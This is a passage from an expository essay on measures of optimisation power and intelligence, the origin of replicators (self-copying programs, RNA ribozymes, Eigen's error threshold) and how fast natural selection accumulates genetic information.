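−log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ]

With the earlier utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million raises the score to 1.58 bits. *Optimisation Measures* rejects the formula because of this sensitivity, but wrongly claims that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily small. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the differences between the real outcomes matter less, and the score approaches that of Yudkowsky's original formula. The paper is still right to reject the formula, because an impossible outcome should not affect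 the score.

*Optimisation Measures* then lists what a good measure should satisfy:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
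6. A random mixture of two actions scores the corresponding average of their scores.
7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

Yudkowsky's formula satisfies conditions 2, 3 and 6 but fails 1, 4 and 5. The main proof shows that a measure satisfies the first six only if it is expected utility in different units, with its zero at the baseline's expected utility. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Such a measure offers nothing new, so it fails condition 7. Because condition 7 is informal, the result does not strictly prove that no measure can satisfy all seven. *Optimisation Measures* calls it moderately strong evidence, since a subtler choice of units might still be interesting.

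The conditions are open to dispute. One reader compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, condition 5 gives the job the higher score for someone who wants income, even though the robbery may be harder. The reply was that a measure might reasonably give credit only for useful optimisation.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested a measure that gives up condition 6. He starts with disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities away from the baseline p, regardless of anyone's preferences. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility:

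minimum of D(p‖q) over all distributions q with E_q[u] ≥ E_a[u], where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

Garrabrant's measure gives a low score to an action that changes a great deal for a small gain, because most of the change was wasted. It subtracts a second term to account for actions that make things worse. Suppose a switch has an even chance of being in the right position. Raising that chance to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 2.3. Making it certain scores infinitely many bits, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives one. Garrabrant's measure therefore works better for actions that make success more likely than for actions that guarantee it.

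### Convergence, selection and control

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without using bits, as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a much smaller target set, and to keep doing so despite disturbances along the way. The ball in the valley qualifies because it rolls back down if pushed part of the way up, but the capped bottle does not, because spilled water doesn't return to it. One of Filan's readers similarly suggested that an ordinary cap stays on the bottle only in a narrow range of circumstances, while a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms would stay on in a far wider range, even if people tried to remove it.

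Flint's definition also deals with the lottery, since repeated draws do not converge on the first winning numbers. But it applies to a whole system, so it does not settle whether the liver, the rest of the body or the employer is responsible for the bank balance. It also does not give a single score, because the range of starting states, the size of the target and the severity of the disturbances are separate quantities. Dovetail's glossary adds retargetability, which is roughly how easily a system could pursue a different target. A guided missile is highly retargetable, while a ball is not retargetable at all.

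Abram Demski, who came up with the bottle cap example, proposed a different division in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can produce candidates, test them and keep the best, like a program that tries out thousands of designs. A control process, like a thermostat or a guided missile, has only one history and must act as events unfold. Yudkowsky's formula suits selection because there are real candidates to count, whereas applying it to a thermostat means imagining what else the thermostat could have done. Some systems combine the two. A chess program, for example, controls a real game by selecting among positions it has calculated.

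### Universal intelligence and the cost of search

A measure of intelligence needs to cover many tasks. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "optimization power" for a broader concept, which they take from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

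Here V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Each environment specifies its own rewards, so nobody can choose the ordering of outcomes afterwards. V has an upper limit, so doing extremely well in one environment adds little to the total. But the formula ignores how much computation an agent uses, and the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run.

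The problem of the arbitrary baseline recurs here, because the length of a program depends on the universal machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. He also proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the measure, which means roughly that no agent beats another when every environment counts equally. The measure can therefore separate agents only if someone chooses unequal weights for the environments.

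Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), propose a measure for living things that does include cost:

search efficiency = log₁₀ (cost of blind search ÷ cost of the organism's actual search)

If random wandering would use a million units of energy to reach a goal and an organism uses a thousand, the organism's efficiency is 3. Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to amoebae that move towards a chemical, and to flatworms that lose their heads in a barium solution and then grow new ones that can tolerate it. They estimate that both do far better than blind search. Biologists can observe how long a worm takes to regrow its head, but the time blind search would take comes from a model of how many possibilities the worm would otherwise have to try. As with the genome program, assuming more possibilities gives a more impressive result.

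### What each measure needs

The table compares the measures by the information they require and how they handle the six cases. Yudkowsky's bits are still usable for comparing natural selection with engineering if the function and the baseline are explicit. They don't measure how efficiently each process searches, so comparing efficiency also requires an estimate of the resources each process uses.

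| Measure | Required inputs | Cases it handles | Cases it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | Outcome, ordering, baseline | Coin and checkers, with a suitable baseline | Ball, cap and later ordering need the description-length test; wealth counts as power |
| Rescaled expected utility | Utilities, baseline, effects of the action | Coin and checkers, with a suitable baseline | Ball, cap, wealth, later ordering |
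| Garrabrant's measure | The same, plus a measure of disturbance | Coin and checkers, though certain success can score infinity | Ball, cap, wealth, later ordering |
| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Knowledge of the system's workings | Excludes coin, ball and cap; no need to guess the ordering | Checkers, if the program only looks up stored answers; gives no score |
| Flint's convergence | Possible states, how they change, target set | Includes ball and checkers; excludes cap and later ordering | A weighted coin counts; wealth; gives no single score |
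| Universal intelligence | Rewards, universal machine, all computable environments | Coin, ball and cap score low; later ordering excluded; wealth matters little | The checkers program scores low because it plays only one game |
| Search efficiency | Goal, search space, blind and actual costs | Checkers; wealth, if spending counts as a cost | Coin, ball, cap, later ordering |

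## Replicators and the start of cumulative search

Replicators and selection are meant to explain how functional complexity arises, whereas bits of improbability measure only how rare a result is, whatever produced it. In his 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky called the time before life an era of accidents. How often an observer would have found a kind of object depended only on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Finding something with 40 bits of optimisation would have meant looking through about a trillion objects, and nobody could have expected to find 1,000 bits in any object in the universe. On his account, the first replicator ended this era.

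### Errors and mass

Yudkowsky doesn't think the first replicator was important for the amount of matter it turned into copies of itself, since any mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed all the copies. He supposes that the replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies. The probability of finding the pattern in a randomly chosen object would then be 10⁻²⁰, so its rarity would have fallen from about 100 bits to about 66. But if every copy had been perfect, copying would not have made any better pattern more likely.

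Yudkowsky considers the copying errors far more important. Each faulty copy was a slightly different design, and a few of these designs copied themselves better than the original. They became common, and errors in copying them produced designs slightly further from the original. Stars had earlier given rise to planets, and planets to tidal pools, but a star that burned unusually long did not make the next star burn longer. The search through copying errors was crude, without sex or DNA to improve it, but it had no competition.

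He imagines someone replacing several tons of early replicators with a few modern cells. The mass of life would shrink, but its history would jump forward by billions of years. The cells would make up the lost mass in a few doublings.

The amount of matter still has some effect, because it limits how many copies natural selection can act on. Suppose a molecule has 100 units, each one of four kinds, and makes ten billion copies with an average of 1% of the units wrong. The copies will include practically every variant with one, two or three errors. A thousand times as many copies would add only the variants with four errors and most of those with five. To get much further, the search has to start again from a variant that worked.

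### Stars, crystals and fire

An object can be common because it lasts, because it causes more objects of its kind, or because natural selection has favoured its kind over others. People easily confuse these explanations.

Stars are common partly because they last, but long-lived stars don't pass on their long lives. Persistence can only sort objects that chance has already produced. Antikythera's *Abiogenesis*, a chapter from a book by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, treats persistence as enough for evolution in a broad sense, so that everything evolves, alive or not.

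A seed crystal goes further, because it acts as a template on which more of the same material settles in the same arrangement. If the crystal breaks, each piece can seed another. This is copying, but if every piece has the same structure, selection cannot favour one over another. Crystals would meet Lewontin's conditions if their flaws carried over into new layers and changed how fast they grew and broke up. Yudkowsky lists a crystal in clay among the candidates for the first replicator.

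Fires reproduce when one lights another, and they vary in how hot they burn and how fast they spread. But a new fire's heat depends on the fuel and wind where it starts, not on the fire that lit it. A fierce blaze in dry pine may start a slow smoulder in damp leaves. Fires therefore do not meet Lewontin's third condition, that fitness is inherited, so no lineage of fires gets better at spreading.

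### A 40-bit target

The advantage of cumulative search is easy to calculate for a simple target, such as a specific string of 40 binary digits. A blind search draws a fresh random string on every try. Each try has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, so the search needs about 1.1 × 10¹² tries on average.

A cumulative search changes one randomly chosen digit at a time and keeps the change only if it helps. Suppose that 20 digits are correct at the start, as in a typical random string, and that every further correct digit brings a reward. At first half of all possible changes help, so the first improvement takes two tries on average. When only one digit is wrong, one change in 40 helps, and the last improvement takes 40 tries. The expected total is:

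40/20 + 40/19 + … + 40/2 + 40/1 ≈ 144

At one try per second, the cumulative search would take less than two and a half minutes and the blind search about 35,000 years.

The advantage disappears if only the complete target brings a reward. No single change to a half-correct string then helps, so a search that keeps only helpful changes never leaves its starting point. A search that also keeps changes that make no difference wanders at random and again needs about a trillion tries. In an intermediate case, each complete block of ten digits brings a reward, and the search redraws one unfinished block at a time. Each of the four blocks then takes about 1,024 tries, for a total of about 4,096. Cumulative search therefore needs both a way to keep earlier successes and a series of steps that each bring some benefit.

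### The error threshold

In this example a correct digit stays correct, but each time real replicators copy themselves, errors undo some of their successes. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how much can be lost before selection fails. *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* summarises his result that above a critical error rate, even the fittest replicators do not survive.

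The calculation concerns a molecule such as RNA, a chain whose units, called bases, come in four kinds. Let L be the number of bases, q the probability of copying each base correctly, and σ the number of times faster the best sequence copies itself than its mutants do. A copy is perfect with probability q^L. The best sequence persists only if its speed makes up for its spoiled copies:

σ × q^L > 1, or L < ln σ ÷ (−ln q)

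When errors are rare, the maximum length that selection can maintain is roughly ln σ divided by the error rate per base, where σ is the best sequence's copying advantage over its mutants. With an error rate of 1% and a tenfold advantage, the limit is 2.3 ÷ 0.01, or about 230 bases. At that length about one copy in ten is perfect, which just cancels the tenfold advantage. At 500 bases only about one copy in 150 is perfect, and the best sequence is lost even though none of its mutants copies itself faster.

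Halving the error rate doubles the limit. Increasing the copying advantage helps much less, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the advantage. Doubling the limit that way would take a hundredfold advantage. The formula treats every error as harmful. If half of the errors did no harm, the limit in the example would be about 460 bases.

Modern cells copy their genes accurately using large enzymes, which take long genes to encode. The first replicators had no such enzymes, so they presumably copied themselves inaccurately and therefore had to be short. But a short molecule may be too simple to copy anything accurately, so it is hard to see how either long genes or accurate copying could have come first.

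### Self-copying programs

Computer programs let researchers look for the first replicator in a system they can observe completely. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reviews earlier attempts. Thomas Ray began his Tierra system with a self-copying program he had written, so he could study only what happens after replication begins. John Koza found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search.

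Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started from random code and set no goal. Their "soup" usually contained 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, including some that copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves again. Random mutation also changed a few bytes. To detect when a self-copying program had taken over, the researchers compressed the soup, because many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes.

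Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Takeovers happened in only three of 1,000 shorter runs of 128 rounds, so few of those in the long runs could have come from replicators present at the start. A hand-written replicator planted by the researchers took over in 22% of short runs, which suggests that many replicators die out early. About half of the long runs still had a takeover without mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves.

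A follow-up from the same Google team undermined that conclusion. The first experiment could detect a replicator only once it had taken over, not when it first appeared. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested programs directly by checking whether most of a program's bytes survived five generations of copying onto random material. They then compared the soup with methods that generate random programs without letting them interact.

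| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the useful byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup beat uniform random sampling by a factor of about six, but it needed about 53 times as many programs as the best random mixture. Knierim and colleagues give this second factor as roughly 25, apparently because they compared the number of programs with the number of interactions, each of which tests two programs. They also blocked interactions that would have combined strings assembled by earlier copying. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. Interaction is therefore necessary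 for replicators to spread, but the first one can arise by chance without it.

This fits Yudkowsky's account better than the original conclusion did, because he assumed that chance produced the first replicator and that cumulative search began afterwards. The table also shows that rarity depends heavily on the baseline. A BFF replicator has a rarity of about 25 bits among uniformly random programs but 16.5 bits in the best mixture, which the researchers tuned using their knowledge of the language. Any estimate for the first replicator on Earth likewise depends on which chemicals were already plentiful.

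The choice of language matters even more. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and then may jump, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators arise, even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Any particular string of 25 bytes has a rarity of 200 bits. Many other strings may also copy themselves, but a few billion random trials can be expected to find only targets with a rarity of up to about 30 bits. In *Computational Evolution*, an independent rerun, replicators still arose when every program took a turn in both positions, but not when execution began at a random point or when both programs ran at once. Self-copying can arise easily from random code in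 some systems, but the experiments don't show whether early chemistry was one of them.

### RNA enzymes that copy RNA

The main candidate for an early replicator is RNA, which can store a sequence and also fold into an enzyme, called a ribozyme. According to the RNA world hypothesis, RNA once served as both gene and catalyst. Testing this hypothesis requires a ribozyme that can copy RNA, ideally including itself. Copying a strand produces its complement, which must then be copied to reproduce the original sequence.

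Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, used one ribozyme (an RNA enzyme) to copy another, the hammerhead, which cuts RNA. Earlier copying ribozymes had made too many errors to preserve a working sequence. The new one was accurate enough that fitter hammerheads replaced less fit ones over repeated rounds of copying and selection. This is cumulative search in RNA, though the copying ribozyme did not copy itself and the search improved a function that already existed. In a Salk Institute statement (2024), Horning described the invention of new functions as an open question.

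Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025) reported exponential RNA replication under repeated changes in acidity and temperature, using a ribozyme that builds RNA from ready-made three-base pieces (*Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*). According to the group's summary at MRC LMB, a molecular biology laboratory in Cambridge, the copied RNAs included parts of the ribozyme itself.

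The closest result to full self-copying came in February 2026. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) searched about 12 trillion short random sequences for any that could extend an RNA strand. After 11 rounds of selection they had three unrelated ribozymes. They put one through seven more rounds and trimmed it to 45 bases, naming it QT45. Earlier copying ribozymes had about 150 to 300 bases, which made them hard to copy and very unlikely to form by chance. Three successes in 12 trillion is a rarity of about 42 bits, though the selection may have missed others.

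QT45 made its complement from a mixture of all 64 possible three-base pieces, with a yield of 0.24% in 72 days, and copied each base correctly 94.1% of the time. In a separate reaction, it made a copy of itself from the complement, with a yield of 0.17% in 72 days. The researchers supplied only the pieces needed for this second reaction, plus one ready-made piece of six bases that helped stop the ribozyme from sticking to its own template.

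Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, writes that QT45 shows ribozymes can replicate themselves. Gianni and colleagues claim only that it performs the two key reactions of a replication cycle, and say that a self-sustaining cycle will probably need faster and more accurate copying. In their standard conditions, half of the QT45 molecules break down in about 117 days, so decay far outpaces copying. Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement*, write that no ribozyme can yet copy itself from single bases. Researchers have achieved cumulative evolution and both steps of self-copying, but not in the same system.

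QT45 is also close to the error threshold. With a tenfold copying advantage, Eigen's formula gives a maximum length of about 38 bases at QT45's accuracy of 94.1%, slightly shorter than QT45 itself. At 97.4%, which a larger ribozyme has reached, the maximum is about 87 bases. Gianni and colleagues made a more realistic model from the measured activity of QT45's mutants. In their model, working variants would make up less than 0.5% of the population at QT45's present accuracy, compared with about 12% at 97.4%.

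Even an accurate ribozyme could lose to parasites. A ribozyme that copies any RNA it meets will also copy useless sequences, which take up its time without copying it in return. According to Higgs, parasites in a well-mixed pool eventually eliminate the copying ribozymes unless copying is perfect. The ribozymes can survive if they stay near their relatives, for example on a surface or inside small membranes. In one of his simulations on a grid, they survived as long as fewer than about 14% of copies had a harmful mutation. For a 45-base ribozyme in which every error did harm, staying below that limit would require about 99.7% accuracy per base. The limit depends on the rates of copying and decay he assumed, but early selection needed some way to keep the benefits of good copying among related molecules.

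The origin of the first ribozyme is also uncertain. *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome* says that an RNA strand of even 40 to 50 bases may be too long to form spontaneously. Higgs thinks RNA first copied itself without enzymes and considers the evidence for this strong, but he acknowledges that nobody has clearly sustained such copying over many generations.

### Chemical networks before genes

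A rival view is that self-sustaining chemistry came before any molecule that stored a sequence. Antikythera's *Abiogenesis* describes how this could have begun in the porous rock of deep-sea vents. Hydrogen would supply energy and minerals would speed up reactions, until some reactions formed a loop that kept itself going. The general form of such a loop is called an autocatalytic set, in which chemicals in the set catalyse every reaction, so the network as a whole makes more of itself.

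Yudkowsky allows that the first replicator may have been a catalytic cycle, with RNA later combining its functions in a single molecule. But his argument requires such a network to pass on its variations, and networks seem to be bad at this. Vasas and colleagues reported in 2010 that self-sustaining networks without genes evolve poorly. In the model they studied, droplets of mixed molecules grow and divide, and their composition serves as their genome. The droplets passed on their composition so inaccurately that selection could not maintain fitter compositions, the same difficulty Eigen found for long sequences.

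Experimental support is also lacking. Higgs notes that autocatalytic sets seem likely in models with enough kinds of molecule and enough catalysis, but that nobody has found a self-sustaining cycle of small molecules in an experiment. There is better experimental evidence for RNA networks. *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* cites an experiment in which RNA fragments assembled into ribozymes that helped to assemble one another, and networks of three grew strongly. But Higgs points out that such ribozymes need a steady supply of fragments they cannot make, and they would not support the evolution of other functions, whereas a general copier would.

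### Selection without replicators

Godfrey-Smith's more basic objection is that natural selection does not require replicators. Lewontin's conditions require inheritance but not copying, so it is enough for offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. Suppose taller plants leave more seeds, so that the average parent, weighted by its number of offspring, is 10 cm taller than the population average. If the offspring inherit 40% of this difference, the next generation will be 4 cm taller on average, even though no plant is a copy of another.

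Godfrey-Smith is right about selection, so cumulative search could have begun before anything as exact as a gene existed. But loose resemblance cannot preserve every kind of design. If each digit of the 40-digit target had a 90% chance of passing correctly from parent to offspring, the offspring of a perfect string would have 36 correct digits on average, but only about one in 68 would have all 40. That accuracy is enough when each correct digit brings its own benefit, as height does for the plants, but a design that fails unless nearly all its parts are right needs inheritance close to copying.

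## Functional information and how fast selection accumulates it

Accurate copying preserves useless sequences as well as useful ones, so a measure of what selection has achieved should count only what makes a sequence work. The biochemist Jack Szostak proposed such a measure, functional information, in 2003, and Robert Hazen and colleagues developed it further in 2007.

### The rarity of a function

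The calculation starts with a specific function, such as binding a particular molecule, and a way to measure how well a sequence performs it. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, a 2023 paper that also proposes a law about the growth of functional information, calls this quantity the degree of function. For an enzyme it might be the increase in the speed of a reaction, and for a sand dune the smallest disturbance that would destroy it. The functional information at level E is:

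I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations whose degree of function is at least E. For example, there are 1,048,576 RNA sequences of ten bases. If 1,024 of them bind a target at least as tightly as some chosen level, the fraction is 1 in 1,024 and that level takes 10 bits. If only one sequence binds more tightly still, its level takes 20 bits.

The formula for functional information is Yudkowsky's formula for optimisation power, with sequences ranked by degree of function and randomly drawn sequences as the baseline. Like his formula, it does not depend on how a sequence came about. The bits measure a level of a particular function, not the molecule itself, so one RNA can score 20 bits for binding one target and almost none for binding another. Experimenters also have to choose the function before they search, or any sequence could get a high score.

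Several other quantities are also called information or complexity. Suppose that a chain of 100 A bases is the only sequence of its length that can do a certain job. The table compares it with a random sequence of the same length that can't do the job.

| Quantity | 100 As, the only sequence that works | Random sequence that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Functional information | 200 bits | 0 bits |
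| Kolmogorov complexity (length of the shortest program that prints the sequence) | Very low | About 200 bits |
| Shannon entropy of a population of identical copies | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Length, or number of parts | 100 bases | 100 bases |

The length of a real genome sets only an upper limit on its functional information. Each DNA base is one of four kinds and can hold at most two bits, so the roughly three billion base pairs of the human genome could hold at most six billion bits. But cells read genes in groups of three bases, and the 64 possible groups specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Choosing among these 21 meanings takes at most 4.4 bits, while three bases could hold 6. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) argue more generally, in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, that even regions under clear selection probably hold less than two bits per base pair,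 because other sequences would work as well.

### Measuring rarity in the laboratory

Nobody can test every possible sequence of a long molecule, so experimenters test a sample. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Szostak searched random proteins for any that bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Laboratories can copy RNA but not proteins, so a technique called mRNA display ties each protein to the RNA that encodes it. As *High throughput sequencing of in vitro selections of mRNA-displayed peptides* explains, chemists attach a small molecule, puromycin, to the end of each RNA. The ribosome, which builds proteins, joins the puromycin to the new protein as if it were the next building block. The experimenters can then keep the proteins that stick to ATP, copy the attached RNA and repeat the search with a mixture richer in proteins that bind ATP.

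To estimate F, the experimenters divide the number of different working sequences they find by the number they started with. This calculation gave the figure of 42 bits for the search that found the ribozyme QT45. Estimates in bits tend to be too high, because a search that loses some working sequences makes the function look rarer than it is. The number of starting sequences also limits how high the estimates can go. The QT45 search began with 12 trillion sequences, so it was unlikely to find a function much rarer than one in 12 trillion, or about 43 bits. Most proteins in modern cells may be far rarer than that.

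The result also depends on how strictly the experimenter defines the function. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* describes an ATP-binding protein that came out of this line of work. Unlike many natural proteins, it stays folded and dissolved only when plenty of ATP is present. The researchers therefore searched for variants that still bound ATP in increasing concentrations of a chemical that unfolds proteins. The proteins that pass this stricter test are a subset of those that bind ATP, so the stricter function takes at least as many bits.

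In 2004, James Carothers and colleagues asked how many more bits of information an RNA needs to perform a function better. They compared eleven RNAs that bind GTP, a relative of ATP, and found that the tighter binders had more intricate structures. The number of extra bits is harder to establish than the direction of the trend, because much of an RNA's structure consists of stems, where two stretches of the chain pair up. The bases in a stem can often vary as long as they still match. Four of the 16 combinations of two bases are standard pairs, so requiring a match takes 2 bits, whereas specifying both bases would take 4. If the weaker pairing of G with U also works, the requirement falls to 1.4 bits.

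Carothers and colleagues acknowledged this ambiguity and offered three ways to count. *RNACompress* later scored the same eleven RNAs by how far a program could compress a description of their structure, and again found that complexity rose with binding strength. Compressed length is closer to Kolmogorov complexity than to functional information, so the agreement supports the trend but does not show how many bits a given improvement in binding takes. Eleven successful molecules also can't show how many simpler ones might bind just as tightly.

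### Kimura's and Worden's limits

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the population geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how fast selection accumulates information. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. He found that it accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population forgoes while a better version of a gene is replacing a worse one.

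A simple case shows where the proportion comes from. Suppose the better version has an advantage s and makes up a fraction p of the population. The average individual then falls short of the best by s(1 − p), while p grows at the rate sp(1 − p). Adding up the shortfall from the starting frequency p₀ until everyone carries the better version gives:

total load = ln(1/p₀)

The advantage s cancels out, because a gene with a smaller advantage adds less load in each generation but takes longer to spread. Without selection, the gene would have taken over with probability p₀. Selection makes this certain, a gain of log₂(1/p₀) bits, so each bit requires a load of ln 2, or about 0.69. With Kimura's figure of 0.199 for the load per generation, selection gains about 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that animals had accumulated around 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million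 years ago.

R. P. Worden derived a similar speed limit in 1995. Intuitively, if two parents have 16 offspring and only two survive to breed, selection has narrowed eight possibilities to one, which is 3 bits. On this view, a species can gain no more than that in a generation, and the bits have to be shared among all the genes under selection.

Worden meant his limit to apply to sexual species too. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), a reader quoted passages showing that Worden had not fully proved this for recombination, the reshuffling of genes between parents. Worden argued that recombination always lowers a related measure of information, and called this a powerful plausibility argument. Another reader cited MacKay's explanation that the limit arises because each genotype in Worden's model has a fixed chance of having offspring,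 regardless of its competitors. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* adds that sperm compete before fertilisation, so some selection takes place without any organism dying or failing to breed. It also disputes Worden's conclusion that humans have no inborn device for acquiring language because there was too little time to evolve one. That conclusion depends on the assumptions about recombination and competition.

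### What recombination changes

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result with a model in which a genome is a string of G binary sites. One value at each site is good, fitness is the number of sites with that value, and only the fitter half of the offspring breed. Without recombination, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √G bits. The 2024 paper *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits MacKay with showing that recombination speeds up the gain of information.

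The difference comes from the source of variation. Asexual offspring differ from their parent only by new mutations, which lower fitness on average once most sites are good, so selection has to make up that loss before it can raise fitness any further. Recombination also makes offspring vary, but without lowering their average fitness. Suppose the genome has G = 10,000 sites and half of them are good, with different good sites in different individuals. The number of good sites then varies with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half of the population average about 40 more good sites than the whole. With free recombination, the next generation can start from this higher average and vary almost as widely.

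Halving the population once adds 40 good sites, which seems to violate the one-bit limit. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay described the same puzzle with a test of 100 true-or-false questions. A friend who has seen the answers can send a pupil only one bit, and uses it to report whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer. A pupil who knows nothing else can expect to score about 54 instead of 50 by giving that answer every time. The four extra correct answers seem to be worth more than one bit.

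The puzzle disappears if the count allows for how uncertain each answer remains. When a fraction p of sites are good and nobody knows which, the information in the genome is:

G × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

This is zero when p is one half, and it equals G when every site is good. The four extra answers in the test and the 40 extra good sites in the first generation of the example are each worth less than half a bit. But once 7,500 of the 10,000 sites are good, another generation adds about 35 good sites, which are worth about 55 bits. Recombination therefore breaks the one-bit limit, although not at the start.

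Halving a population does not in itself limit the information gained to one bit, because selection does more than answer a single yes-or-no question. Specifying which 500 of 1,000 individuals survive would take about 995 bits, though Yudkowsky correctly objected that this is not the amount that ends up in the gene pool.

MacKay's result depends most on the assumption that each good site adds the same benefit regardless of the rest of the genome. Worden replied that this is too unrealistic for the result to apply to any living thing. When genes help only in particular combinations, recombination can break up the combinations selection has favoured. The model also assumes that selection removes exactly the less fit half and that luck plays no part. Real sexual populations should therefore gain less information than the model predicts, but neither objection restores a general limit of one bit.

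### Gaining information and keeping it

Hledík and colleagues derived a bound that covers both kinds of population. They define genetic information by comparing what happens under selection with what would happen without it:

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u)/φ(u)], summed over all outcomes u

Here ψ is the probability of an outcome with selection, and φ is its probability without selection. If selection fixes n particular bases and leaves the rest to chance, D is 2n bits, and rerunning evolution would reproduce only those n bases. If selection spread a population evenly over only the fraction F of sequences that work, D would be −log₂ F, the same as the functional information.

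The outcomes can be the make-up of the whole population, the genome of one individual or its traits. Information about traits can't exceed information about genomes, which can't exceed information about the population, so a limit on the last is a limit on all three. For a population of N individuals, Hledík and colleagues proved that:

gain in D per generation ≤ k × N × C

The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is 1 bit. The earlier limits allowed a gain of roughly C per generation, and the new one allows N times as much.

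Kimura and Worden got the lower figure because they left chance out of their calculations. A new gene with no advantage still has a 1 in N chance of taking over a population of N. To make its success certain in one generation, selection would have to stop every individual without it from breeding, and would gain only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection only improves the gene's odds. It gains little information from any one gene but can gain a great deal from many. It can gain up to N bits per unit of C, because it uses very little C to change the route by which a gene spreads. With an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents and a C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify 10% of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and some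 of it later reversed.

Keeping information is a separate problem, because mutation keeps damaging sites that have become good. If selection only removes new errors, C can be above zero in every generation without the population gaining any information. When selection on each site is strong, a population can maintain about ln 2 ÷ μ bits per unit of C, where μ is the mutation rate per site. When selection is weak, the figure rises to about N ÷ [μ(1 + 4Nμ)].

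Hledík and colleagues tested the second formula by simulating 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining sites and a mutation rate of 0.0005. Weak selection maintained 88 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per site, with a C of 0.0012 per generation. That is about 71,000 bits per unit of C, close to the predicted 74,000 and roughly 50 times the figure for strong selection. Without recombination, a similar population maintained less information at any given C.

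Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, had found a similar contrast by treating breeding as a way to send messages. In his thought experiment, Alice is in prison and can communicate only by breeding fruit flies. She selects flies for many generations and releases them, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information she can send this way is a limit on how much selection can put into a single genome. If Bob could catch many flies, she could encode the message in the mixture of flies, but no single fly would contain it.

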